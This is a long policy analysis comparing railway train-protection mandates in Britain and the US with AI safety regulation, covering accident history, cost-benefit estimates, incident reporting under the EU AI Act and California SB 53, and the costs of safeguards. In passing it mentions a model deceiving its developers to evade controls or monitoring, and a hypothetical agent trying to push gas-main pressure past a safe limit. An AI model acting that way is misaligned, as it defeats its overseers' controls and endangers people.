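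Hidden feared that if no further accident of the relevant kind occurred before 1991, "the urgency may be lost". He based this fear on the history of AWS, the cab warning that drivers can cancel. Within days of the 1952 Harrow collision, which killed 112 people, British Rail's management announced that it would install AWS widely. Thirty years after its introduction, AWS still did not cover the whole network. One reason was that trains last more than 25 years, so a railway that fits equipment only to new trains takes a generation to equip its whole fleet.

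The urgency faded despite more accidents. In March 1989, while Hidden was still hearing evidence, trains passed red signals within two days of each other, leading to fatal collisions at Purley and at Bellgrove in Glasgow. Five people died at Cowden in Kent in October 1994 after a driver passed a red signal on a single-track line. Hidden's recommendations, like the NTSB's, were not legally binding, and in 1995 Britain rejected network-wide ATP because of its cost.

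### Southall and Ladbroke Grove

On 19 September 1997, a high-speed train passed a red signal at Southall in west London and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The high-speed train carried ATP equipment from the Great Western trial, but the equipment was switched off. In August 1999 the government made the Railway Safety Regulations, which required train protection but accepted the cheaper, partial TPWS in most places.

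Two months later, on 5 October 1999, a local train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, also in west London, and collided head-on with a high-speed train, killing 31 people. The local train had no ATP, although it was running on one of the two trial routes. The legal requirement already existed, so this accident cannot have caused it, although it is the British accident that people most associate with train protection.

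It led John Prescott, the deputy prime minister, to ask the engineer Sir David Davies to propose a national train protection strategy, as Railway Gazette reported. Three public inquiries followed, and ORR, the British rail regulator, counts 200 recommendations from them. The joint inquiry into train protection, led by Lord Cullen and Professor John Uff, reported in March 2001. It asked the government to require full ATP by 2008 on every route where trains exceed 160 km/h, according to Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain*.

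That October, a minister told Parliament that full ATP was in place on the Great Western main line, the Chiltern line and the Heathrow Express, that two more lines would follow, and that TPWS would cover the whole network by the end of 2003. According to Hansard (2001), the official record, the government was still waiting for the Health and Safety Commission's advice on full ATP, due the following spring. The government never wrote the inquiry's 2008 deadline into law.

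### Do disasters cause mandates?

The United States has had far more preventable train accidents than legal requirements for train protection. The NTSB (2021) counts 154 accidents that it investigated and that PTC would have prevented, from Darien in 1969 to a collision at Carey, Ohio, in 2019. In its 2019 testimony, the board put the deaths at almost 300. That averages about three accidents a year and two deaths per accident. Most were too small to hold national attention for long. The true total must be higher, because the board investigates only significant railway accidents.

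The six best-known cases show no clear relation between the number of deaths and the legal result.

| Accident | Deaths | State of the technology | New legal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darien, 1969 | 4 | Older train stops, expensive to maintain | None |
| Clapham Junction, 1988 | 35 | ATP trials planned, no system chosen | None |
| Silver Spring, 1996 | 11 | PTC prototypes under test | None |
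| Southall, 1997 | 7 | TPWS in development | Partial protection (1999) |
| Ladbroke Grove, 1999 | 31 | TPWS available, ETCS still immature | None for full ATP |
| Chatsworth, 2008 | 25 | A PTC system approved in 2006 | PTC by end of 2015 |

The state of the technology fits the results better. Governments legislated when officials could name a particular system, or at least an agreed list of functions, and set a date for railways to have it. After Ladbroke Grove, Britain kept to the system it could install within four years and put off the one the inquiry preferred.

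Six cases are too few to prove much, and readiness depends partly on cost. TPWS was attractive because it was cheap as well as already available. PTC was expensive, and going from one approved system on one railroad to a national network took another 12 years. Chatsworth also happened, by coincidence, when a bill had nearly passed. These cases suggest that a disaster can speed up a requirement that people have already worked out, but seldom produces one from nothing. A disaster can also increase support for a measure that would not have prevented it, as Clapham did for ATP.

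For AI, this means the engineering standards that exist before a serious accident will largely determine what a legislature can require after it. Legislators could easily write a hard limit on pressure or payments into law at short notice, but not a requirement for "effective classifiers", because nobody has agreed how to measure their effectiveness. If an accident happened tomorrow, legislators in a hurry might well require a stop button because it is easy to describe, even if the harm had happened in less than a second, too fast for anyone to press it.

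### Who reports and investigates AI incidents

Legislators can learn from an accident only if someone reports it and finds out why it happened. Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives the first duty to the provider of a high-risk system, which must report a serious incident to the authority that supervises such products in the country where it occurred. A serious incident is one in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

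- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must normally report the incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. Because Article 73 covers high-risk systems, it will have little practical effect until the postponed rules on those systems start to apply in December 2027. Under a separate requirement, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

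The provider must also investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. This is sensible because a company can overwrite a model more easily than a railway can hide the evidence of a crash. The authorities can demand documents and conduct their own inquiry, but the company has the engineers, the records and the first opportunity to explain what happened.

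California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include injuries caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and any harm from a catastrophic risk. Even if no one is hurt, developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

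The Office of Emergency Services collects these reports, but SB 53 does not make it responsible for finding out what caused the incidents. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymous, combined information each year from 2027. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, which may encourage reporting, but lawsuits are poorly suited to finding engineering faults. In its accident reports, by contrast, the NTSB names the railroad, gives the probable cause and tells every other railroad what to change.

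Neither law creates a body as independent as the NTSB. The AI Act requires national authorities to act impartially, and they are separate from the companies they supervise, but they also enforce the Act. If an accident happened because an authority had accepted a weak safeguard, or because the rules had a gap, that authority would have to investigate its own work. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation to avoid that conflict. The US Department of Commerce researchers who test AI safeguards are in a similar position to the NTSB before 1974, because they work inside a department with other interests.

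The NTSB could investigate if an AI system caused an aircraft crash or a train collision. For an accident at a power station or a bank, no equivalent board would investigate the AI system's role. A new board would need access to models, logs and staff without the company's permission, and engineers who could use that access. The railway record suggests that it would also need a way to get others to act on its recommendations. The NTSB had independence, expertise and public respect, but it still waited 21 years after issuing recommendation R-87-16 for a law.

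### When the first accident could be the largest

The American railways learned from many accidents that were terrible but limited in size, since a collision can kill only the people on the trains and those close to the line. Some AI accidents would have similar limits, and for those a legislature can reasonably wait for evidence. If an invoicing agent can lose at most £2,000 a day, its owner can bear a few months of mistakes while finding out whether the agent needs a tighter limit.

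Waiting for accidents before requiring controls is much harder to defend when a single failure could affect a whole electricity network, or when thousands of organisations run the same model and it fails everywhere at once. Suppose one hazard causes three accidents a year and each kills two people, roughly the American rate for accidents that positive train control would have prevented. Another hazard has a one in a thousand chance each year of killing 6,000 people. Both kill six people a year on average. Over 50 years, the first gives investigators about 150 accidents to study, while the second has a 95 per cent chance of causing none, which many people would take as proof that no control was necessary.

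There are good arguments against legislating early. Nobody knows the probability of a very large AI accident, so a regulator could justify almost any expense by assuming a high enough figure. A law written without experience may also require the wrong device. If Britain had made full ATP compulsory in 1986, railways might have spent years installing equipment that was soon obsolete. These arguments are stronger against a detailed technical requirement for every AI system than against a simple limit on a system whose worst failure engineers can already describe, such as a controller that could burst a gas main.

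They also leave room for a law that relies on near misses. Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems*, written after the joint inquiry, says that British trains were still passing more than 500 signals at danger each year. Very few of these incidents led to a collision, but in the rest a driver had still gone beyond a limit, and only distance, luck or another person's action had prevented something worse. The railway could count the incidents, see where they happened and fit protection there first. Article 73 does not require a similar count for AI. If an agent tries to raise the pressure in a gas main past its safe limit and a separate device blocks it, the provider need not report the attempt, because nobody was harmed.

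An interlock would make near misses easy to record, because it has to detect an attempted action to block it. The counts would need careful interpretation, since some blocked actions would be harmless and a badly set limit would block many of these. A regulator could avoid much of this problem by requiring reports only when an action would have crossed a physical safety limit, and by asking for the cause as well as the count. It could then tighten the rules for a type of system after a run of serious attempts, without waiting for one to succeed.

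## Disputes over cost and benefit

When Congress made PTC compulsory in 2008, it overruled an objection that the regulator had made for decades. The NTSB requested a study after Darien, and in 1972 the Federal Railroad Administration replied that automatic train control was not feasible for the time being because of its cost and the amount of equipment it required. Schanoes notes in *Congratulations, NTSB!* that the NTSB accepted this answer and closed the recommendation.

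American agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of any major rule, even one that Congress has ordered them to issue. The regulator therefore repeated the estimate in 2009, although the result could not change the decision.

### How the regulator reached 16 to 1

In July 2009 the regulator published a proposed rule and estimated its costs and safety benefits over the next 20 years. With future money discounted at 7 per cent a year, the estimated costs were $10.0 billion and the benefits $608 million, a ratio of about 16 to 1. At 3 per cent, the costs were $13.8 billion and the benefits $931 million, or about 15 to 1.

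The ratio was worse in the final rule, issued six months later in January 2010. The Federal Railroad Administration expected costs to be about 22 times benefits at a 7 per cent discount rate and 20 times at 3 per cent. Costs had fallen slightly because the agency excused some passenger routes with little freight traffic. Benefits had fallen by more than a quarter because the Volpe Center, a research centre inside the Department of Transportation, had revised its study of what preventable accidents cost.

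| Final rule, 20-year totals in $ millions | At 7% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Central offices and development | 263 | 283 |
| Equipment beside the track | 2,415 | 2,903 |
| Equipment on locomotives | 1,391 | 1,614 |
| Maintenance | 5,479 | 8,406 |
| **All costs** | **9,548** | **13,206** |
| Deaths prevented | 176 | 269 |
| Injuries prevented | 133 | 204 |
| Property damage prevented | 104 | 159 |
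| Delays, clean-up, evacuations and similar | 27 | 42 |
| **All safety benefits** | **440** | **674** |

With help from the industry, the regulator estimated that buying and installing the equipment would most likely cost $5.5 billion. It assumed that maintenance would cost 15 per cent of that sum each year, or $816 million.

Estimating the benefits took more steps, which *Preventing a Regulatory Train Wreck* (Ellig and Horney, 2016) sets out. The Volpe Center estimated the cost of past accidents that PTC could have prevented. The regulator added several notorious accidents missing from the database, allowed for precautions that railroads had already taken, and assumed that PTC would prevent 80 per cent of the remaining losses. This gave a benefit of about $65 million a year, of which some 40 per cent, or $26 million, came from preventing deaths. The Department of Transportation valued a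 prevented death at $6 million in 2009, so the regulator expected PTC to save a little over four lives a year. The cost of PTC, minus all its other benefits, comes to roughly $300 million per death prevented.

Discounting reduces future sums because money available now can earn a return. A cost of $100 in 20 years counts as $26 today at a discount rate of 7 per cent and as $55 at 3 per cent. Federal guidance prescribes both rates. The higher rate represents what private capital could earn elsewhere. Railroads expected more than that, and some rejected any investment that returned less than 20 per cent.

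The choice of discount rate makes little difference to the ratio of costs to benefits, because more than half of the cost is maintenance, which recurs every year as the benefits do. A higher rate does make PTC look somewhat worse, since a railroad buys the equipment early and collects the benefits later. But once the system was complete, the railroads would be spending $816 million a year on maintenance to avoid $65 million of accident losses, and no discount rate could make those benefits exceed the costs. At 7 per cent, installation alone would have cost about nine times the benefits.

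The regulator also tried lower and higher cost estimates. At a 7 per cent discount rate, the ratio of costs to benefits was about 15 to 1 in the cheapest case and 37 to 1 in the most expensive. The regulator acknowledged that the costs would "far exceed the benefits" but said the Act gave it no latitude to avoid the rule. GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (2010) repeated the totals to the congressional committees responsible for railways and found that the regulator had followed the correct procedure.

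### What PTC eventually cost

The largest freight railroads spent nearly $11.5 billion on developing and installing PTC, according to the Association of American Railroads' *America's Railroads Meet PTC Mandate, Look to the Future*. Commuter railroads expected to spend more than $3.5 billion on equipment (METRO Magazine's *Commuter rail making significant progress on PTC, study finds* (2016)). The total is about $15 billion, which matches Schanoes's rough total. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* gives a slightly lower official estimate of $14 billion. These figures are undiscounted, so they should be compared with the regulator's best guess of $5.5 billion for installation. The railroads paid almost three times that amount, and well over the $9.4 billion in the regulator's most expensive case.

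The regulator's estimate for maintenance was probably too high. It had assumed that annual upkeep would cost 15 per cent of capital cost, but commuter railroads expected about 3 per cent, or an extra $100 million a year. Testimony from CSX, a freight railroad, put upkeep for the whole industry at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If upkeep runs at 3 per cent of a $15 billion capital cost, it comes to $450 million a year, about seven times the safety benefit the regulator had predicted.

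Nobody, including the railroads, knows the true cost of operating and maintaining positive train control (PTC). GAO's *Agencies’ Estimates of Operations and Maintenance Costs for Positive Train Control* (2024) covers a survey of all 29 commuter agencies that had to install PTC. Only 17 could give complete estimates for 2022. Most agencies had laid PTC over older signalling, and their staff maintained both without recording the hours spent on each. Among the 17, PTC's share of operating costs ranged from less than 1 per cent to 12 per cent, with a median of about 4 per cent, and 15 expected the cost to rise.

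### Would the equipment pay for itself?

A computer that tracks every train and can send messages to the cab might do more than prevent collisions. Supporters of PTC argued that railroads would also save fuel, run more trains on the same track and deliver goods more punctually. If they were right, comparing the cost with the safety benefits alone left out most of the benefits.

The freight railroads themselves had once intended their train control systems of the 1980s to help run the business as well as to improve safety. They wrote business cases for them, but dropped the systems in 1993 with little public explanation. Ten years later Congress asked the regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, to look at the wider benefits. The resulting study, *Benefits and Costs of Positive Train Control* (2004), took most of its business figures from a contractor, Zeta-Tech. The more ambitious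 of the two designs it covered would replace the existing method of running trains and cost $2.0 billion to $3.7 billion to install. The yearly results for that design were as follows.

| Who gains, and how | Estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Railroads, net return on their investment | $25 million to $202 million |
| Shippers, from faster and more reliable deliveries | $1.55 billion to $2.5 billion |
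| Fewer rail accidents of the kind PTC prevents | $40 million to $96 million |
| Fewer road accidents, as freight moves from lorries to trains (2010) | $266 million to $511 million |
| Less air pollution (2010) | $62 million to $120 million |
| Lower highway costs (2010) | $35 million to $68 million |

The extra rail traffic would cause accidents costing $20 million to $40 million a year, so the net safety benefit on the railway was even smaller, at less than 1 per cent of the total.

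On these figures PTC was a very good investment for the country and a poor one for the companies that would have to buy it. The study assumed that competition would force railroads to pass on about 80 per cent of any productivity gain to their customers. The gains on the roads would go to motorists and, through cleaner air, to the public. That could explain why the railroads did not install PTC voluntarily, and it is a reasonable economic argument for a government to require it.

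But the railroads disputed nearly all the assumptions. They argued that other technology could produce many of the savings without PTC, and that PTC alone would not produce them. A railroad can transmit a locomotive's fault codes, for example, with a radio and some sensors but no automatic brakes. The regulator presented both sides and endorsed neither, because no railroad had yet run such a system on a large scale. Resor, Smith and Patel were optimistic, estimating an annual return on investment of 44 to 160 per cent. They expected that equipping 99,000 route miles would cost at most $4.4 billion, or about $44,000 a mile. The large freight railroads eventually spent about $214,000 a mile on the 53,676 miles they had to equip. Inflation accounts for some of the difference, but far from all of it.

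The dispute resumed after the final rule. The regulator had left business benefits out of its main calculation and tested them separately. American freight railroads spent about $8.75 billion a year on diesel. If PTC helped drivers pace their trains and use 5 per cent less fuel, the railroads would save $437.5 million a year, nearly seven times the annual safety benefit. With gains like this, and if freight moved from road to rail, PTC might cover its cost within 20 years at a 3 per cent discount rate or 25 years at 7 per cent. The regulator warned that nobody had shown these gains to be feasible. Cautious braking curves might even reduce capacity in the early years.

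In April 2010 the railroads' association filed a study by the consultants Oliver Wyman. They estimated the business benefits of PTC at no more than $413.2 million over 20 years (Progressive Railroading, 2010). Even with the $440 million in safety benefits added, costs were 11 times the total benefits. The consultants found no case in which PTC would increase a line's capacity.

The Chlorine Institute, which represents chlorine producers and shippers, reached the opposite conclusion with a study by another firm, L. E. Peabody. It told the regulator that the official analysis "vastly understates the technology’s benefits". Progressive Railroading (2010) also reported that the institute had a financial motive. If PTC brought only safety benefits, railroads could argue that the shippers of dangerous chemicals had made it necessary and should pay a large share of the cost. If it also saved fuel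 and time, the railroads would be paying for something they could use themselves. Each side had hired consultants whose answer suited its finances. Oliver Wyman's clients also had a reason to make the law look expensive while they were fighting over its details.

Later experience has matched the railroads' low estimate of the business benefits more closely. In 2020, Schanoes judged that the railroads had cancelled out those benefits by keeping their old signalling alongside the new system. He thought they had avoided the harder task of making the new system's location data reliable enough to replace the old signals. This doesn't quite prove Oliver Wyman right, because the railroads chose the design that made the low estimate come true. But a company facing a deadline has good reason to choose the design with the fewest unknowns.

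### Congress and the missing alternatives

Ellig and Horney criticise Congress more than the regulator. Writing for the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that generally favours lighter regulation, they reviewed six hearings held between 2005 and 2007 and the two main committee reports. Across the six hearings, only one official mentioned the 2004 study, and only one railroad executive gave a cost estimate, of $5 billion to $8 billion. No witness estimated how many deaths PTC would prevent. The Senate committee's report gave a figure of seven deaths and 55 injuries a year, but without a traceable source.

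No one compared PTC with other ways of reducing the same accidents or considered fitting it to fewer lines. The Act contained more than a dozen other safety measures, from training standards to grants for level crossings, and Congress adopted them all without asking which gave the most safety for the money.

This criticism is fair up to a point, but it may overstate how little the legislators knew. The Senate report recorded the railroads' view that the benefits did not justify a cost of $6 billion to $8 billion, so legislators knew roughly what the objection was. They were entitled to reject a cost-benefit result, but their failure to look for a cheaper way to achieve the same end is harder to defend.

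Excluding the quietest lines would not have improved the ratio of cost to benefit much. In 2012, after a lawsuit by the railroads, the regulator allowed them to exclude lines that would no longer carry passengers or the most poisonous chemicals by the end of 2015. It estimated that this would save $620 million, at a 7 per cent discount rate, and give up at most $26.7 million in safety benefits. The estimated savings were therefore at least 23 times the lost benefits, close to the ratio of cost to benefit for the whole system. A law limited to the busiest passenger lines might have had a better ratio, but the committees did not ask for that calculation.

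### Britain's decision of March 1995

Britain compared alternatives and decided against fitting ATP across its whole network. British Rail studied its two ATP trials and reported in 1994 that fitting the whole network would cost a net £759 million or so in cash over 20 years, according to Hansard (1996). The Health and Safety Commission, the independent body that advised ministers, accepted the study and concluded that ATP in this form was not "reasonably practicable". British safety law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and the courts take this to mean that employers need not spend a sum grossly out of proportion to the risk.

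On 30 March 1995 the transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, told Parliament that he accepted the advice in full. Hansard (1995) records his reasons. The accidents that ATP would prevent caused about 3 per cent of deaths and injuries on the railway, excluding trespassers and suicides. The number of serious SPADs had been falling for five years. The commission believed that other safety spending would save more lives and give better value.

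Under Mawhinney's decision, the trial lines would keep ATP, new high-speed lines would have it as standard, and engineers would consider it for major resignalling schemes. For the rest of the network, British Rail and Railtrack, the new owner of the track, were working on cheaper devices. One would remind drivers not to set off against a red signal at a station, and might deliver up to 25 per cent of the benefit of network-wide ATP. Another was an improved warning system, similar to the later TPWS, that would brake trains approaching a red signal too fast.

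An outside assessment, *The Economics of Automatic Train Protection in Britain* (Evans 1996), accepted that ATP would certainly save lives but agreed that its costs far outweighed its benefits. In the same year, Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander published a paper that used ATP to illustrate the statistical difficulty of estimating the consequences of accidents, which any such judgement requires. Most collisions kill nobody and a few kill dozens, so the average death toll over any short period depends heavily on whether it includes one of the worst collisions.

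### The value of a prevented death

To judge whether £759 million was too much, officials needed a value for preventing a death. Economists estimate this by asking what people will pay for a small reduction in risk and scaling up the answer, not by pricing any particular person's life. If each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of being killed, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one death on average.

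When Britain's Health and Safety Executive assessed TPWS, it valued a prevented death at £2.65 million in 1997–98 prices, while the value for road safety was £1.14 million in 2000 prices (Hansard 2002). Preventing a rail passenger's death thus justified more than twice as much spending as preventing a motorist's, partly on the theory that the public particularly dreads accidents that kill many people at once.

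To justify £759 million at £2.65 million per death prevented, ATP would have needed to prevent about 286 deaths over 20 years, or 14 a year. This calculation is rough, because the prices come from different years and it leaves out injuries. The collisions at Cowden, Southall and Ladbroke Grove, which all followed a SPAD, killed 43 people in just under five years. Had ATP prevented deaths at that rate for 20 years, each death prevented would have cost about £4.4 million, which is less than twice the £2.65 million standard. At three deaths a year, the figure would have been nearly £13 million. Network-wide ATP would therefore not have been good value by the railway's own generous standard, even if it had prevented deaths at the rate seen in a run of accidents that shocked the country.

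The American gap is far wider. The cost per death prevented was $300 million, about 50 times the official value, so a modest change in that value could not have affected the result.

### Arguments for paying anyway

One argument for going ahead is that the past may be a poor guide to the worst accident. The chlorine leak at Graniteville killed nine people, caused breathing problems in 554 and forced 5,400 from their homes, even though it happened in a small town. The American regulator recognised that averages could miss such events, so it added the notorious accidents by hand, and these made up 41 per cent of the benefits.

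To break even at 7 per cent, however, the benefits had to be about 22 times as large. To make up the difference through lives saved alone, PTC would have to prevent about 230 more deaths a year, the equivalent of nine Chatsworth collisions. Preventing one disaster that killed about 4,500 people every 20 years would have the same effect. No passenger train collision could kill that many people, but a chlorine tank car that ruptured in the middle of a large city conceivably could. The argument for PTC is therefore much stronger for lines that carry poisonous gas through cities than for the rest of the network.

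Public aversion to large accidents supports some extra spending, but less than people often suppose. By 2002 the Health and Safety Executive had stopped encouraging the use of a higher value for preventing a death on the railway than on the roads. Research into what people would pay to reduce risks, and expert evidence to the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, had persuaded it to use the same figure for both. People are more upset by one crash that kills 30 than by 30 separate deaths, but that doesn't mean they want to let two motorists die to save one rail passenger, which is roughly what the higher value implied.

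The argument from duty does not depend on the numbers in the same way. Passengers cannot see the signals, choose the driver or apply the brakes. A railway that knows how to prevent a driver's mistake from killing them, but declines because of the price, is imposing a risk on them, whereas a motorist accepts a risk that he or she partly controls. Many people find this convincing, and the law in most countries demands more of those who carry passengers for money. But the railway owes the same duty to a passenger who might die in a derailment caused by a broken rail, and it fails that passenger if it spends on ATP the money that would have repaired the track.

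The argument that the money would save more lives elsewhere has merit. At £2.65 million a life, £759 million would prevent 286 deaths, provided that enough other measures existed at that price and somebody paid for them. Mawhinney's statement named several such measures but set no budget for them. In the United States the money belonged to private companies, which might have spent it on track or on dividends. The railroads' association argued that positive train control (PTC) would take funds from other safety technology, but it did not promise to spend a fixed sum on that technology if Congress relented. A government that rejects a safety measure on these grounds ought to say which cheaper measures it will fund, and by when.

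### What AI controls cost

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated the cost of compliance. For an average high-risk system costing about €170,000, it expected the provider to spend a further €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 on verifying compliance, a total of between 5 and 9 per cent of the system's price. An organisation using the system might spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time for human oversight.

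An average like this can hide large fixed costs. In the Commission's supporting study, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that setting up a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 for a company that had none. A large manufacturer of medical devices already has such a system, but a new company with a single product would have to set one up, and would pay more for it than the product costs. None of these figures includes the cost of an independent interlock.

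For classifiers, the main running cost is computing. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that their safeguards added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a redesigned version added only about 1 per cent. The new version runs a check that takes very little computing on every conversation, and uses the larger classifier only when that check finds something suspicious. A company that spends $1 million a month on running a model would pay an extra $237,000 a month for the first version and about $10,000 for the second. Classifiers also wrongly block some requests, which may matter more to customers.

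A hard limit needs hardly any computing, because the software only has to compare a number with a ceiling. The effort goes into choosing the right ceiling and making sure the AI system cannot act without going through the check.

Positive train control (PTC) cost much more than first estimated, while the computing cost of this kind of classifier fell by more than 90% in a year. A legislature that relied on the 2025 figure would have greatly overestimated the burden. A safer law would specify the required result and leave the method open, as the PTC law did, and would have a regulator publish new cost estimates every year or two.

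### Estimating benefits without an accident record

The American regulator could quantify safety benefits because it had decades of similar accidents to count, and even then its estimate changed by more than a quarter in six months. Nobody has such a record for most high-risk uses of AI. The Commission's proposal estimated costs but did not put a monetary value on the harm prevented.

Analysts can still turn the question round and ask how likely an accident would have to be for the control to be worth its price. If the control costs *c* a year, prevents a fraction *e* of accidents, and each accident does harm worth *H*, the control pays for itself when the yearly probability *p* of an accident without it satisfies

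*p* > *c* / (*e* × *H*)

Suppose an AI system regulates the pressure in a gas main. A separate limiter costs £20,000 a year and would prevent 80 per cent of bursts. Each burst would do £50 million of harm, including deaths. The limiter is worth having if the chance of a burst without it exceeds one in 2,000 a year. For a company with 100 such sites, that threshold is an average of one burst every 20 years. Engineers who know the equipment can reasonably disagree about whether the true risk is above or below that, and they would soon get evidence from a log of blocked attempts.

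The method is much less useful when nobody can estimate the harm. If a safeguard on a general-purpose model costs $100 million a year and works 80 per cent of the time, it breaks even when the annual chance of a $1 billion accident is one in eight, or when the annual chance of a $1 trillion accident is one in 8,000. People who disagree about the worst case will disagree about the safeguard, and the formula can't settle that. But to use it, each side has to state a probability and a size of loss, which neither side had to do in the congressional hearings on PTC.

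Either way, a regulator should not enter a benefit of zero merely because no accident has happened yet.

### Cheap to copy, costly to retrofit

Central offices and development made up less than 3 per cent of the expected cost of PTC. Nearly all the rest was for equipping and maintaining individual locomotives and stretches of track, so covering twice as many miles cost almost twice as much. With software, most of the cost is in development. Once a company has written and tested a permission check for one refund agent, it can add the check to 1,000 others for almost nothing. A control may therefore be excellent value across a whole market even if it is poor value for a single customer.

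This holds only where the systems are alike and have a place to add the control. An older installation may let the AI system operate a valve directly, with no point between them where a separate device could intervene. Engineers then have to redesign the connection, test it and perhaps shut down the plant while they work.

Suppose a control costs £2 million to develop, £5,000 to include in a new system and £50,000 to add to an existing one. Protecting 1,000 new systems would cost £7 million, and protecting 1,000 existing ones £52 million. If the expected benefit is £20,000 per system over its life, or £20 million in total for either group, the requirement passes a cost-benefit test for new systems and fails for existing ones, even though the risk is the same.

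Waiting therefore adds a cost that the American regulator could largely ignore in its studies. When it reported in 1994 and again in 2004, most of the railway already existed, so PTC would have been a retrofit in either year. But companies are still installing most of the AI systems that a law on interlocks would cover, and each year without a requirement adds to the number that would need an expensive retrofit. The EU AI Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its duties begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. This spares their owners the cost of a retrofit, but postponing the duties has increased the number of systems that may never have to comply.

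## Installing a partial system first

After rejecting network-wide ATP, Britain adopted TPWS, a cheaper system that protects selected places. Its sponsors expected full ATP to replace it within about ten years, but it is still the main protection on most British lines.

### How TPWS checks a train's speed

TPWS uses pairs of wire loops lying between the rails. One pair lies some way before the signal, with a short gap between its two loops, and transmits only while the signal is red. When a train crosses the first loop, a timer on board starts. If the train reaches the second loop before the timer runs out, it is going too fast, and the equipment applies the brakes. The speed that triggers the brakes is therefore

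set speed = distance between the loops ÷ timer setting

With loops 18 metres apart and a one-second timer, the set speed is 18 metres per second, or about 40 mph. To allow 60 mph, engineers would move the loops about 27 metres apart. Freight trains have weaker brakes and carry a longer timer. At 1.2 seconds, the same 18-metre gap gives a freight train a limit of 15 metres per second, or about 34 mph. The track equipment doesn't have to detect the type of train, which helps to keep it cheap.

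A second pair of loops lies at the signal itself. These two are right next to each other, so a train detects both at once and brakes whatever its speed.

TPWS checks speed at one point and then not again until the signal, so whether it stops a train in time depends on the train's speed and the room beyond the signal. Suppose the first pair of loops is 300 metres before a red signal and set to 40 mph, and there is a junction 250 metres after the signal. The emergency brake takes two seconds to act and then slows the train at 1.2 m/s². If the driver never brakes, the results are as follows:

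| Speed of the train | What triggers the brakes | Where the train stops |
|---|---|---|
| 39 mph | Loops at the signal | 160 m past the signal, 90 m short of the junction |
| 75 mph | Loops before the signal | 235 m past the signal, 15 m short of the junction |
| 100 mph | Loops before the signal | 620 m past the signal, 370 m beyond the junction |

The fastest train would still be doing about 67 mph when it reached the junction. Moving the loops farther out would give it more room to brake, but drivers braking normally would then cross them at higher speeds, so the set speed would have to rise too. Ordinary TPWS is not effective above 75 mph, according to Railnews (2026). Some signals have an extra pair of loops farther back, called TPWS+, which extends useful protection to about 100 mph.

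The result also depends on the brakes. If the 75 mph train slowed by only 1.0 m/s², it would run almost 80 metres beyond the junction. Something similar happened at Didcot, Oxfordshire, in August 2007. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB, 2008) found that a high-speed train had stopped where it obstructed a junction, narrowly avoiding a collision. Its brakes were better than the railway's standards demanded but worse than the designers of the TPWS installation had assumed. Full ATP uses braking data for the particular train, whereas TPWS loops have to suit nearly every train that runs over them.

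### What the 1999 regulations required

The Railway Safety Regulations 1999 required full ATP where it was reasonably practicable and TPWS otherwise, as a minister explained in Hansard (2002). The requirement covered all trains and the whole network, with a deadline of the end of 2003. The government had already accepted that ATP was not reasonably practicable for the network as a whole, so TPWS became the normal way to comply.

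"Throughout the network" meant at selected locations. The regulator's *Signalling system evolution and historical context* describes the legal minimum as protection at higher-risk signals and junctions, at the most critical permanent speed restrictions and on the approach to buffer stops. The railway has since gone beyond that minimum on some routes. The selection was sensible, because a train that passes a red signal at a junction may meet another crossing its path, while one on plain track may have a long empty stretch ahead. But on plain track, a driver may still have only AWS as a safeguard.

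Because TPWS was fitted only at the dangerous places, it cost a fraction as much as full ATP. The industry estimated that it would still remove over 80 per cent of the risk that ATP could prevent.

### What TPWS achieved

The industry forecast the 80 per cent figure before the programme was complete, and it had a financial interest in the cheaper system. The accident record allows a rough check. Between March 1989 and October 1999, SPADs led to at least five fatal collisions in Britain: Purley, Bellgrove, Cowden, Southall and Ladbroke Grove. At that rate, there would have been nine or ten more between the end of 2003 and October 2024.

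Newswav's *Train driver killed and dozens injured as two trains collide near Bedford* reports that a collision in mid-Wales in October 2024, which killed one passenger, was Britain's first fatal crash involving more than one train for over 25 years. That count must leave out Great Heck in 2001, where a car on the track derailed an express into the path of a freight train, but the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) could not have prevented that crash.

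TPWS doesn't account for all of the improvement. The number of SPADs fell from more than 500 a year around 2001 to 288 in 2023/24, and much of that fall probably came from better training and management, since TPWS acts mainly after a driver has made the mistake. But if fatal collisions had fallen only in proportion to SPADs, we would still expect five or six over the period, and the chance of none would be well under 1 per cent. Something was also limiting the consequences of SPADs, and TPWS is the obvious candidate. The record is consistent with the industry's estimate of 80 per cent, but it would also be consistent with 70 or 90.

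The mid-Wales collision happened near Talerddig on the Cambrian line, which already had ETCS. RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig* (2026) attributes it to several parts of the railway and how they interacted, so full ATP does not remove every risk of collision either.

### A stopgap for ten years

The law already required TPWS when Uff and Cullen's joint inquiry reported in 2001. The inquiry accepted TPWS as a short-term measure with immediate benefits, but for no longer than ten years, because it expected ATP to arrive soon as part of the European ERTMS programme. According to the regulator, TPWS should have been an interim measure until 2009 at the latest.

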